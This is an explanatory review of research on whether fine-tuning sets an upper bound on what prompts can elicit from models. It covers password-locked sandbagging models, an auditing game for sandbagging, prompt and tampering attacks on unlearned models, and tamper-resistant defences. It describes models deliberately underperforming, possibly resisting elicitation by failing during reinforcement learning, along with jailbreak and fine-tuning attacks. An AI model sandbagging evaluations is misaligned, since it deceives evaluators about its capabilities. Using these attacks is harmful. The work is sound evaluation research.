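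Reinforcement learning often reached high scores in fewer steps when it followed a short round of supervised training on mediocre demonstrations than when it was used alone. The demonstrations only have to make the model succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to have successes to reward. An evaluator who has both flawed demonstrations and a reliable way to grade answers should therefore combine supervised training with reinforcement learning.

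### Locks trained from the start, and other differences from real models

These locks may be easy to undo because the team added them to finished models with a fairly short training run, while a real model's hidden ability might be bound up with everything else it learned. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small transformers of 18 million parameters from scratch on a toy task. In each problem, the model must apply a sequence of functions, drawn from a set of 32 simple ones, to four numbers. Without the password, half of the 32 functions leave the numbers unchanged.

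Some of these models were trained with the lock from the first step, while others learned the full task first and the lock afterwards. The models locked from the start all eventually unlocked, but they needed two to four times as much data to reach the same level of recovery. That is still little data when the starting figure is a handful of examples. But an evaluator does not know how an ability was hidden, and an amount of training that was ample for one model may be too little for another. The score would then be below the ceiling only because training stopped too early.

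The team lists other reasons its results may be too optimistic. The locked models learned a simple rule, to answer well if the password is present and badly otherwise, while real models may hide abilities for reasons that depend on context in complicated ways. The weak models had been trained to attempt the task, so reinforcement learning had some partial successes to build on, and a real model may not produce any. The strong behaviour had also been trained recently, so it was probably easy to recover.

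Another limitation is that Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their models resist jailbreaks, and they consider the models a poor fit for testing prompt-based attacks. A clever prompt might unlock such a model without the password. Their experiments therefore compare fine-tuning with one prompt that required no search, and do not show how well a determined search would have done.

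### An auditing game with stronger locks

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, built locks that withstood attempts to open them by searching for prompts. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. The red team prepared five models, some of which scored lower on certain tests unless a trigger was present. The blue team had to identify those models and the tests affected.

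Two of the five models were password-locked. Both started as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and learned to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The red team made one, Cedar, underperform broadly, and its password was a string of otherwise unused tokens. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text. Its password was a two-space indent in the list of tools, and it did badly with the usual four spaces.

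In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It tried sixteen system prompts and prompts containing solved examples, read transcripts, and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. Prompting raised Cedar's scores less than those of some models that had no hidden capabilities, and the blue team concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy, even though there was a prompt that unlocked it. The gap between the best prompt evaluators find and the best possible prompt usually can't be measured, but here it could be, and on several tests it was large.

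In the second phase, the blue team could fine-tune the models. For each test, it trained the model many times on a single correct demonstration from a Claude model and kept the version that scored highest. This raised Cedar's score on every test above its score with the password. The blue team ran out of time before it could fine-tune Oak on the hacking exercises. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

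Oak's password raises that score by only 13 points, so R is about 2.7. The fine-tuned score would have been a valid upper bound on the score with the password, but it would have greatly overestimated the password's effect. Taylor and colleagues warn that the size of the rise from fine-tuning could mislead evaluators about how much the model was hiding. The extra 22 points may reflect ability that the original model also had but failed to show, or skill that Oak learned from the demonstration. If the original model already had the ability, another prompt might bring it out too, so evaluators could not safely discount it.

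Fine-tuning also raised the scores of models that were hiding nothing. One of these, Baobab, gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the trusted model that the blue team used for comparison, gained 10 points on a group of reasoning problems. The clearest case was tic-tac-toe, where training on one demonstration took most models close to a perfect score. The computer opponent always plays the same way, so a model can succeed by repeating memorised moves. Here the training taught the ability, so the scores after training are weak evidence of what prompts could have drawn out of the models before it.

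These gains made it hard to use fine-tuning to tell which models were underperforming on purpose. After the second phase, the blue team had still classified only two models correctly, partly because it suspected honest models whose scores had risen. A rise in an honest model's score matters less when fine-tuning is used to set an upper bound, because the aim is to exceed the score any prompt could reach. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the same kind of task as the tests to remove any underperformance, without first trying to establish whether it was deliberate.

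For some models, however, the training has to match the test. Cedar improved on most tests after training on almost any one of them, and a demonstration of a hard science question raised its hacking score by 17 percentage points. With Oak, a demonstration from the reasoning problems raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not change its hacking score. This limits the encouraging result on transfer between subjects, because a model can underperform so selectively that training on other tasks does not unlock the hidden capability. Evaluators who trained Oak only on harmless tasks would have reported an upper bound well below what Oak could achieve with two-space indentation.

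Training the models to stop refusing did not help either. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tests declined. Some earlier studies had unlocked hidden ability this way, but Taylor and colleagues point out that those often used training requests much closer to the tests. Cedar and Oak scored low because of wrong answers and botched tool calls, not refusals. A helpful-only version of a model may therefore still score low for reasons other than refusal.

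The game's final round involved two locked models made from the same base, and the game used tests with clear right answers. A model that underperforms for its own reasons might also resist training meant to correct this. It could do well on problems that resemble the training problems and badly on others, or it could deliberately produce the exploration failure that occurred by accident on mathematics, failing so consistently during reinforcement learning that there is no success to reward.

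### A lock that fine-tuning did not open

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) gave password-locked models further training intended to make the hidden ability harder to recover. They then compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering as ways to recover it. Steering alters a model's activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer while it runs.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that Hofstätter and colleagues could elicit hidden ability with both prompting and fine-tuning, but not with steering. Only fine-tuning worked on code generation, so they recommended it to evaluators.

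Le and colleagues repeated the test on ordinary password locks with eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using grade-school science questions. Average recovery from fine-tuning ranged from 90% to 103% of the gap between the locked score and the password score. Fine-tuning reached or passed the password score on eight of the eleven models. Recovery was lowest on Gemma-2-2B (90%) and Llama-3-8B (92%). The gap on each was 82 percentage points, so their fine-tuned scores fell about 8 and 7 points short of the password score. Even with these easy questions and simple locks, an evaluator who treated the fine-tuned score as an exact upper bound would have been wrong on a few models.

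The harder lock gave a very different result when Le and colleagues rebuilt it on a small model. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap, while the password still brought accuracy to within 4 percentage points of the original model's. Suppose a password raises a score from 5 to 95. Recovering 19% of that gap would leave the fine-tuned model at about 22, and a developer with a danger threshold of 50 would conclude that the model was safe by a wide margin.

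The best possible fine-tune would have unlocked this model, but the training run did not find it. When the team removed the weights that the extra training had added, the ordinary lock came back, and fine-tuning opens ordinary locks.

How often this would happen is unclear. The result comes from one small model and one way of fine-tuning it, and Hofstätter and colleagues had more success fine-tuning the password-locked models they built. A larger budget or better demonstrations might have closed the gap. Someone also had to train the model specifically to hide its ability, so this is more of a concern with a dishonest developer than with an ordinary one. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also includes a model built to withstand elicitation by training. For its password-locked model, it judges elicitation methods against the score the model gets with the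 password, which is the known ceiling.

Steering changes a model's activations instead of its weights, and Le and colleagues found that a different version of it works on ordinary locks. They measure how certain activations differ between good and deliberately bad answers, then set them to the values that go with good ones. This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on the same eleven models, but none of it on the rebuilt harder lock.

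The method also needs examples of the model behaving honestly, and on the password-locked models these came from using the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) raises the objection that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need elicitation. When Le and colleagues tried a version without the password, it recovered about 28% of the gap on a test of hazardous knowledge.

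Their work also shows that a test can overstate recovery. On a harder-locked model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, the new steering method appeared to recover 89% of the gap when the team looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the method recovered only 35% of the gap with coherent text. A multiple-choice score of this kind would overstate what an attacker could get from the altered model, since an attacker who needs instructions has little use for a correct letter.

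## Sixty-five unlearned models: fine-tuning compared with held-out prompt attacks

A password-locked model comes with a very good prompt that is already known, but real attackers have to search for one, so Che and colleagues compared fine-tuning with several kinds of prompt search. They measured how much knowledge of hazardous biology each attack recovered from 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that seemed to have lost it. If fine-tuning is an upper bound in practice, the best fine-tuning attack should score at least as high as the best prompt on every version.

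The versions had gone through unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose specific knowledge. Unlearning often suppresses knowledge without erasing it, so the model scores low on a test even though it still has the ability. Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer could accidentally produce a sandbagging model by using a shallow unlearning method.

### The models and the attacks

Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods. Each trains the model on 1,600 passages from biology papers with dangerous uses, along with up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages to help preserve its general ability. Among these methods, GradDiff raises the model's prediction error on the dangerous passages, while RMU and RR disturb the internal activations those passages produce. ELM trains the model to write like someone who does not know the subject. TAR repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attacker and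 trains the model to resist it. The team saved eight copies of the model at even intervals during each training run, making 64 models, and added a TAR model that the method's developers had already published.

They scored the models on WMDP-Bio, where each question has four options, so guessing gives about 0.25.

Five of the eleven attacks work through the prompt. Two use the model's gradients to choose tokens, one favours text that the model assigns a high probability, one has a language model write and revise the prompt, and one uses a prompt written by hand. The other six are tampering attacks, which change the model itself. Two alter its activations while it runs, one prunes the weights that matter least, and one, benign fine-tuning, trains it on Wikipedia text. The last two are adversarial fine-tuning on biology papers, one using LoRA and the other updating all the weights.

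Every attack had to be universal, meaning that it used the same text or the same change to the model for all questions. This makes an attack less likely to succeed by forcing particular answers. It also applies the same rules to prompts and fine-tuning, as the formal argument requires.

The training data favoured the prompt attacks, which could adapt to the format of the test. The team tuned them on 64 WMDP-Bio questions that it left out of the scoring, while the adversarial fine-tuning used papers and no multiple-choice questions. The prompt attacks also used far more computation, since a gradient-guided search took thousands of passes through the model and a fine-tuning run took a few dozen at most.

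Neither the unlearning nor the fine-tuning used the prompt attacks, so the team calls them "held-out" and treats them as stand-ins for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### How often fine-tuning came out ahead

The better of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The five prompt attacks were all published methods or simple variations on them, so the team added a harder test. Team members from the UK AI Security Institute ran a proprietary prompt attack that the other researchers could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

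One new attack therefore raised the failure rate from about 1.5% to 7.7%. The higher figure is probably the better guide, because a real attacker may also have a method that the evaluator has never seen.

For each unlearning method, the table gives the scores of the copy that best combined losing biology knowledge with keeping general ability. The last column covers attacks on activations as well as on weights.

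| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

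On the eight unlearned models, the best tampering attack scored 7 to 40 percentage points higher than the best prompt. With seven of the methods, tampering restored most of the original model's knowledge.

The fine-tuning seems mostly to have restored old knowledge rather than taught new material. In one setting, a single gradient step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods, and those passages can hardly contain the answers to a test on dangerous biology. The best scores also stop at about the original model's level, whereas training that taught the subject might have gone past it.

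Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning runs used at most 16 gradient steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes runs with 400 examples and 25 or 50 steps. Some of the results behind the 64-out-of-65 figure may therefore come from longer training. This does not affect the single-step result.

### A stronger prompt, found later

The wide gap between prompts and tampering could mean that no prompt can recover the knowledge, or that the five prompt attacks were weak. For ELM, weak attacks explain at least part of the gap. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried simple, unoptimised rewordings on models that Che's team had released. They turned questions into poems or conversations, translated them, replaced technical terms and put irrelevant text in front.

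On the ELM model, irrelevant text in another language raised the score from 0.33 to 0.55. This is far above the 0.38 that the earlier prompt attacks reached, but well below the tampering score of 0.71. An evaluator who relied only on the earlier prompts would have reported a maximum that a few lines of filler text could exceed, while the fine-tuned score remained an upper bound. On the models from the other seven methods, the rewordings gained at most 4 percentage points and also stayed below the tampering scores. The comparison is approximate because the two teams may not have scored the same copy of each model.

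The same study may help explain why the methods differ. Jang and colleagues trained small classifiers to read the correct answer from the activations of another 7-billion-parameter model. After ELM unlearning, the classifiers did much better when the prompt included the filler text. After RMU unlearning, they recovered nothing useful with or without it. ELM seems to leave knowledge that an unusual prompt can still reach. RMU may make the knowledge unreachable by any prompt, yet tampering raised an RMU model's score to 0.57, so the upper bound for that model could be far above what any prompt can achieve.

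### Refusals, and models with nothing to recover

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison to test how well the attacks overcame refusals instead of recovering lost knowledge. They used nine public variants of the same Llama model. Developers had trained eight of them to refuse harmful requests, several with defences against jailbreaks, and the ninth to comply with everything. An automated grader called StrongREJECT scored how fully a model complied. Adversarial fine-tuning, using at most 64 examples of compliance and 16 steps, beat the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models.

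The exception was the model that complied with everything. Fine-tuning had no refusals to remove from it, but a prompt attack still produced a small further gain. Similarly, the best prompt beat every tampering attack on the original Llama model, which isn't included in the count of 64 out of 65 because that count covers only unlearned models.

This pattern matters because most released models have not undergone unlearning. They usually just answer the questions on a multiple-choice knowledge test, so they resemble the original Llama more than the 65 altered versions. Since their answers already reveal their knowledge, the remaining gain may be a few points from handling the questions better, and prompts tuned on 64 of those questions are well suited to gaining those points. Fine-tuning on similar questions would probably have closed much of the gap, though the team did not try it.

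Fine-tuning also did not tend to produce higher scores than Cascade, a proprietary attack from Haize Labs that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. The comparison was uneven because the fine-tuned models received each request in a single turn, while Cascade could use much longer prompts and adapt them to the model's last reply. Running Cascade on the fine-tuned models would give a fairer upper bound.

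### Predicting prompt attacks and exceeding them

An evaluator might use a tampering attack to get a score that no prompt will beat, or to tell which of several models is more vulnerable to prompts. An attack can be good for one purpose and useless for the other. If an attack always gained exactly half as much as the best prompt, it would predict prompt attacks perfectly but never exceed them. An attack that restored every model to 0.70 would exceed nearly all the prompts in the table but could not show which models are more vulnerable to prompts.

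Adversarial fine-tuning is closer to the attack that restores everything. Tampering took the RR model to 0.66 and the ELM model to 0.71, a small difference, although prompts worked much better on ELM. In the biology experiments, the gentler attacks (changes to activations, pruning and benign fine-tuning) best predicted prompt success. The correlations were weaker for the UK institute's attack, and only those for pruning and benign fine-tuning remained clear. In the refusal experiment, which had just nine models, the team found no clear correlation between fine-tuning and the five published prompt attacks.

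Che and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which summarises many related measurements in a few combined ones, to the gains from all eleven attacks on all 65 models. They gave more weight to the models where unlearning had worked well. Three components explained 89% of the variation. A model that resists one attack therefore tends to resist similar ones, and evaluators can learn something about an untried attack from the ones they have run. But the largest component separates the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from the other nine, which is consistent with those two being weak predictors.

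The team also measured how much tampering results improve a forecast of the worst prompt attack. They fitted linear regressions that estimate the best prompt attack's success on a model from the results of a few other attacks. They tested each regression on models from an unlearning method it had not been fitted to, and kept one prompt attack at a time out of the inputs. With four predictors, adding tampering attacks raised the correlation between forecast and result from 0.77 to 0.83. (The paper's text calls these figures correlations, while the matching figure shows R², the share of the variation that the forecast explains.)

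That is a modest gain, and the team thinks it understates the value of tampering. The two strongest prompt attacks both use gradients, and their results correlate at 0.88, so a regression that includes one can already predict the other well. A new real-world attack may not resemble any that the evaluator has run. When the aim was to predict the average prompt attack instead of the worst one, tampering results did not consistently help.

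Neither use carries over reliably to a different test. The UK AI Security Institute also scored the models on its own evaluation of biological capability. After allowing for the models' ordinary WMDP-Bio scores, the team found that the WMDP-Bio gains from most tampering attacks were only weakly related to results on the institute's test. The relationship was somewhat stronger for pruning and benign fine-tuning.

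### Limits of the engineering analogy

Che and colleagues present tampering as a version of the engineer's overload test. An engineer who designs a beam to carry three times the expected load knows roughly what that load will be and that a heavier one strains the beam more, but an evaluator does not know how much the best prompt could gain. Fine-tuning is also a different kind of stress from a prompt, not just a larger one, so a model that withstands fine-tuning could still fail against a prompt.

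The scores in the table show how uncertain the safety margin is. Tampering raised ELM's score a little over three times as much as the best of the five prompt attacks did. It raised RR's score about 20 times as much, and the original model's only a fifth as much. These ratios are rough because some of the gains are only a point or two, but no evaluator could have used such results to set a safety factor in advance.

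The team acknowledges that prompts and tampering may work through different mechanisms inside the model. The formal ceiling is unaffected, since it includes every prompt on the unchanged model whatever its mechanism, but the difference is a reason not to treat 64 successes out of 65 as a forecast. If a fine-tune beats prompts only because both undo the same suppression, a prompt that works in some other way may outperform it, as seems to have happened with the original model.

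### One base model and short training runs

The team notes that its data points are not independent. All 65 models descend from one model with 8 billion parameters, and the eight copies from any one training run have much in common. Counting methods instead of copies leaves about eight trials. Even if the ceiling had held in all eight, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level.

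The ceiling also depends on how hard the evaluators train the model. TAR was the only method that kept the tampering score low, at 0.36. But it trains the model against a simulated attacker that takes only 16 steps, about as few as many of the attacks used in the test, so the low score may show only that the model resists short training. The TAR model also did very badly in conversation, scoring 0.12 on a general test compared with the original model's 0.78, so TAR may have destroyed some of its knowledge.

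A later experiment shows that fine-tuning on a small budget can set the upper bound far too low. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, adjusted a defence on the model Qwen3-8B until it worked well against a weak LoRA attack, which had at most 64 steps and data that was only 2% harmful. After that attack, the model scored 0.07 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, but after full-strength LoRA fine-tuning instead, it scored at least 0.82.

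Training data also affects how much knowledge fine-tuning recovers. On another unlearning benchmark, *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that training on a mixture of forgotten and retained material recovered the most, while either kind alone recovered little. Che's team used either hazardous or harmless biology papers in each run, so a mixture might have raised some of their upper bounds.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes much larger attacks, with adversarial fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The longest runs that Che and colleagues list total about 205,000 tokens, less than a thousandth as many. But training on 300 million tokens of biology could teach the model the subject afresh and raise the upper bound far above what any prompt could elicit.

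*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives every unlearned model the same small fine-tuning run on 50 documents. It uses the scores only to rank the models, not as upper bounds, because a stronger attack would recover more unlearned knowledge from each one.

### Larger and newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison, with many prompt attacks and many fine-tunes, on a larger or newer model. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) includes a small comparison that uses a different set of facts to forget and a model with 3 billion parameters, which is smaller than Che's. It found retraining on the forgotten material "substantially more aggressive than prompt-based attacks", which agrees with Che's result.

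*TamperBench* covers far more models but tests only refusals. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, trying about 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. On every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 while largely preserving general ability. Jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful requests written as jailbreaks, was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21. It averaged 0.84, against 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all the weights and 0.81 for LoRA, so the three differed little on average.

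The team accepted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score. Without that limit, the attack that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful cut its score from 59% to 18%. A model that impaired may comply with every request but give little useful help. Without a check on general ability, an upper bound on harmful answers will therefore overstate what an attacker could get from a jailbroken model that still works properly.

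In smaller trials, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after LoRA fine-tuning, matching or exceeding the 8-billion-parameter models in their families. Fine-tuning therefore remains a strong attack at these sizes. But Hossain and colleagues ran no prompt attacks for comparison, and larger models often make better use of their prompts, so the gap that Che's team measured at 8 billion parameters could be narrower at 70 billion.

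## Models with removable modules: fine-tuning only the weights a user is served

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from weights that the model also needs for other tasks. Roland and colleagues instead train models in which separate modules learn virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for a company's private code. A developer could then switch the virology module off for the public and leave it on for a vaccine laboratory. The public's prompts would run only on the weights left on, so a fine-tune meant as an upper bound on what those prompts can elicit should change only those weights.

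### How the modules learn

Roland and colleagues call their method gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). It changes the feed-forward network in each block of a transformer. The original network stays as the core, and GRAM adds a small network beside it, a module, for each restricted subject. The output of the layer is the sum

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where E₁ is the core, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and mᵢ is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

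In the main experiment, the ordinary model has 800 million parameters and each of the four modules adds 49 million. The training data is about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each restricted subject. A batch of virology papers passes through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module but updates the shared weights (everything outside the modules, including the core and the attention layers) only half the time. Batches of general text update the shared weights, and sometimes a randomly chosen module too, so that the core works about equally well with a module on or off.

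The shared weights therefore also learn something from the virology papers. Switching off the module removes only what the module learned, and only a test can show how much virology knowledge remains in the shared weights.

### Turning loss into a compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure ability by a model's loss on held-out text, which is higher the worse the model predicts it. Losses are hard to compare directly, because late in training a small improvement can take as much computing power as a large one did earlier. The team therefore converts each loss into an amount of training. They train an ordinary model on all the data, which they call the baseline, and measure its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way. Then they fit the curve

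L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted numbers. Solving for s gives the step at which the baseline reached a given loss ℓ:

L⁻¹(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀.

The compute ratio of a model M on a subject D is

CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(ℓ(M, D)) / L⁻¹(ℓ(baseline, D)),

where ℓ(M, D) is the model's final loss on that subject. The baseline itself scores 1.

In a smaller experiment on children's stories, the modules learned story topics instead of dangerous subjects. With the module for stories about deadlines switched off, a GRAM model had a compute ratio of 0.61 on those stories, meaning it predicted them as well as the baseline had after 61% of its training.

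A model can score fairly high without the removed ability, because predicting a story about a deadline mostly takes ordinary English. A separate model that had never trained on the topic scored 0.65. Converting loss to a compute ratio also magnifies small differences. With the made-up values α = 0.1 and s₀ = 0, a loss 5% above the baseline's gives a ratio of 1.05⁻¹⁰, or 0.61. So a compute ratio doesn't measure the share of dangerous facts a model retains. Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predict text, which they acknowledge may not give a complete picture.

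The stories also show how much the shared weights can learn about a restricted topic. The ratio on removed topics was 0.69 when batches on a restricted topic never updated the shared weights, and 0.89 when they always did. Developers have a reason to allow some of this leakage, because the same updates raised the ratio on the topics a user keeps from 0.88 to 1.04.

### Keeping the removed module out of the test

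In another experiment, Roland and colleagues multiplied the virology module's output by a number they increased from 0 to 1. The compute ratio on virology rose steadily to about 0.98, while performance on general text stayed the same. An evaluator who left the module on would therefore start from almost full virology ability.

Evaluators can exclude the module without deleting it by setting mᵢ to 0. The gradient for its weights is then also 0, so the training examples cannot change them.

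Roland and colleagues say that they fine-tune "a copy of each evaluated model", but they don't state in the main text or appendices which weights the training updates. The scores suggest that the removed modules stayed off. In the story experiment, models averaged 0.95 on topics whose modules were on, while copies fine-tuned to recover removed topics reached only 0.86. It is unclear whether the training updated all the other weights, including any modules still on for that user. Fine-tuning should be able to change all of those weights if it is meant to give an upper bound on what the user's prompts can achieve.

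Each combination of modules also needs its own test. Four modules give 16 combinations, and fine-tuning for every missing subject in every combination would take 32 training runs.

### The elicited forget test

Roland and colleagues call a model's average compute ratio on the removed subjects its forget score. They take the same average again after fine-tuning, call it the elicited forget score, and use it to test whether an ability is gone or only suppressed. They cite *Quantifying elicitation of latent capabilities in language models* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2025), among other work, for this distinction.

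For each removed subject, the researchers take 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens from that subject's training data, about half a million tokens. They fine-tune the copy on this sample for up to 200 passes, at a quarter of the original training's peak learning rate. They measure the loss on held-out text throughout and report the lowest value. Picking the best of many measurements on the same text slightly overstates the attack's success, but overestimating is the safer error for an upper bound.

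The exact scores below come from the story experiment, which used models of 26 million parameters and a smaller attack of 75 steps on 128 short sequences from each removed topic.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA branches | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
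| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Data filtering trains a separate model for each group of users and leaves the restricted topics out of the training data. The LoRA branches share one filtered model, whose weights the team freezes before training an adapter for each topic. MaxEnt trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the removed topics.

The filtered models are the control, so the rise of 0.09 in their score measures how much the models learned from fine-tuning. GRAM's score rose by the same amount and ended slightly lower, so there is no sign of hidden knowledge in its remaining weights. MaxEnt ended at 0.98, close to the baseline. The same training took the filtered models only to 0.87, so some of MaxEnt's recovery must have come from knowledge that unlearning left in place.

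The pattern was similar with 800 million parameters and the four realistic subjects. GRAM and the LoRA branches came close to data filtering, and GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. Filtering took five times as much training because it needed a new model for each of five sets of permissions. MaxEnt scored low on the removed subjects at first, but fine-tuning reversed most of the drop.

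The control's reliability depends on how well its training data was filtered. In a test with models of 400 million parameters, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data, and the filtering method treated all unlabelled text as general text. The resulting model scored 0.85 on the subjects it was meant to exclude, against 0.60 for GRAM. They suggest that once a module has specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly trains that module. Evaluators who used a poorly filtered model as a control would mistake some elicitation for new learning, because the model would already have learned part of the subject.

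Roland and colleagues did not attack these models with prompts, so their results don't show whether the fine-tuned scores exceed what prompts could reach. They argue that withholding an ability gives stronger assurance against jailbreaks than training a model to behave well. But their models had no safety training, so there were no refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. They also don't know whether turning such a model into a chat assistant would weaken the separation between its modules.

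### A fixed attack on larger models

The team then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more data for the larger ones. The user kept access to virology but not to the other three subjects. As the filtered models grew, they fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects but still matched it on general text and virology. Their elicited forget score started high and fell towards the forget score as model size increased. GRAM and the LoRA branches followed the same trend, although the team trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters.

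Some of this apparent progress comes from the test itself, which always gives the attacker half a million tokens per subject, while the training text on each subject grows from about 2.4 million tokens for the smallest model to about 250 million for the largest. The attacker's sample equals 22% of that text at 50 million parameters, 1.3% at 800 million and 0.2% at 5 billion. The baseline has learned more about each subject at larger sizes, so the same sample closes less of the gap. Roland and colleagues expected the elicited score to fall partly for this reason. Keeping the sample at 1.3% would take about 3.3 million tokens per subject for the largest model.

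Whether the budget should grow with model size depends on what evaluators want to know. Eliciting a hidden ability may take only a few examples at any size, as it did in most of the password-locked models, so half a million tokens could still be ample. But the scaling experiment didn't include an unlearned model, so it doesn't confirm that the test would still expose suppressed knowledge at 5 billion parameters. For an open-weight model, the budget should match how much fine-tuning an attacker could do, and half a million tokens is very little by that standard.

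Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their budget "models a limited adversary". The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used nearly 600 times as many tokens.

The LoRA branches suggest what fine-tuning on more data can achieve. Each branch starts from a model that lacks a subject and trains an adapter on all of that subject's text, which is roughly what an attacker with a copy of the filtered weights would do. At 800 million parameters, training on about 40 million tokens of virology, mixed with general text, brought the compute ratio on virology to about 0.95. This took 76 times the data of the elicited forget test and almost closed the gap to the baseline, although the model had no earlier virology training to elicit and its original weights were frozen.

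The 0.95 figure is the more realistic one for an attacker who holds the weights. It would probably be far too high as an upper bound on what prompts can achieve, because current models usually accept far fewer than 40 million tokens in a prompt.

### Counting the tokens an attacker needs

Evaluators can also fix a target score and measure how much training is needed to reach it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, do this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They take a large collection of web text, remove documents, starting with the most medical, until a fifth of the tokens are gone, and pretrain models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, DETER adds one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicts such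 papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered collection. For each model, Glarou and Jaggi use the training settings that reach this target with the fewest tokens.

These are the results for their largest models, with about 1 billion parameters. The middle column shows how much higher the loss on medical questions was than the unfiltered model's.

| Method | Extra loss on medical questions before the attack | PubMed tokens needed |
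|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering, which hides individual medical words | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU unlearning | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

RMU degraded medical answers the most, yet the attacker needed only one and a half times as many tokens to restore them as after filtering alone. DETER degraded them slightly less but required over 20 times as many. The score before an attack was therefore a poor predictor of how many tokens recovery would take. A single score after a fixed attack can be just as uninformative. Evaluators who stopped after half a million tokens would have seen three models reach the target and one miss it, but would not have learned that the fourth needed about four times as many tokens.

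About 2 million tokens is only 0.01% of the number used to pretrain the model, and an attacker with the weights could easily fine-tune on that many, so the multiple is less reassuring than it sounds. The advantage over filtering grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters, but Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler version of DETER on the largest model, so the results at different sizes are not strictly comparable.

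Surprisingly, the filtered model needed only 0.10 million tokens, a fifth of the sample that Roland and colleagues use. But the two targets differ. The unfiltered model had learned its medicine from web pages, so the filtered model may have matched it on PubMed papers partly by getting used to how such papers read. Roland and colleagues put general scientific papers in every model's training data partly to rule out this effect, and their baseline had trained on the restricted papers themselves.

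### Defences that block training but leave prompts alone

DETER's models learned medicine more slowly than models that had never seen the removed documents. A model trained to resist fine-tuning might therefore learn more slowly than its filtered control and still have knowledge that a prompt could elicit. Evaluators would then wrongly conclude that the model had no hidden knowledge, because they would normally infer this when a model gains no more from fine-tuning than its control.

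The problem is clearest with the defence that Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose in *Gradient Immunity*. A developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to train, except for a small protected component after the last transformer layer. When someone trains the model on a harmful example, this component blocks the gradient from reaching the earlier layers, so they learn little or nothing from the example. The component would also distort the model's output, so a second fixed part reverses the distortion, leaving the model's answers almost unchanged. Across six combinations of model and dataset, harmful fine-tuning left the attack success rate close to its level before release.

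Since the defence hardly changes the model's answers, a jailbreak that works on the original model should also work on the protected one. But fine-tuning that leaves the protected component alone would barely raise the score. In the earlier notation, M could then be well below B, and evaluators would report an upper bound that an ordinary jailbreak could exceed.

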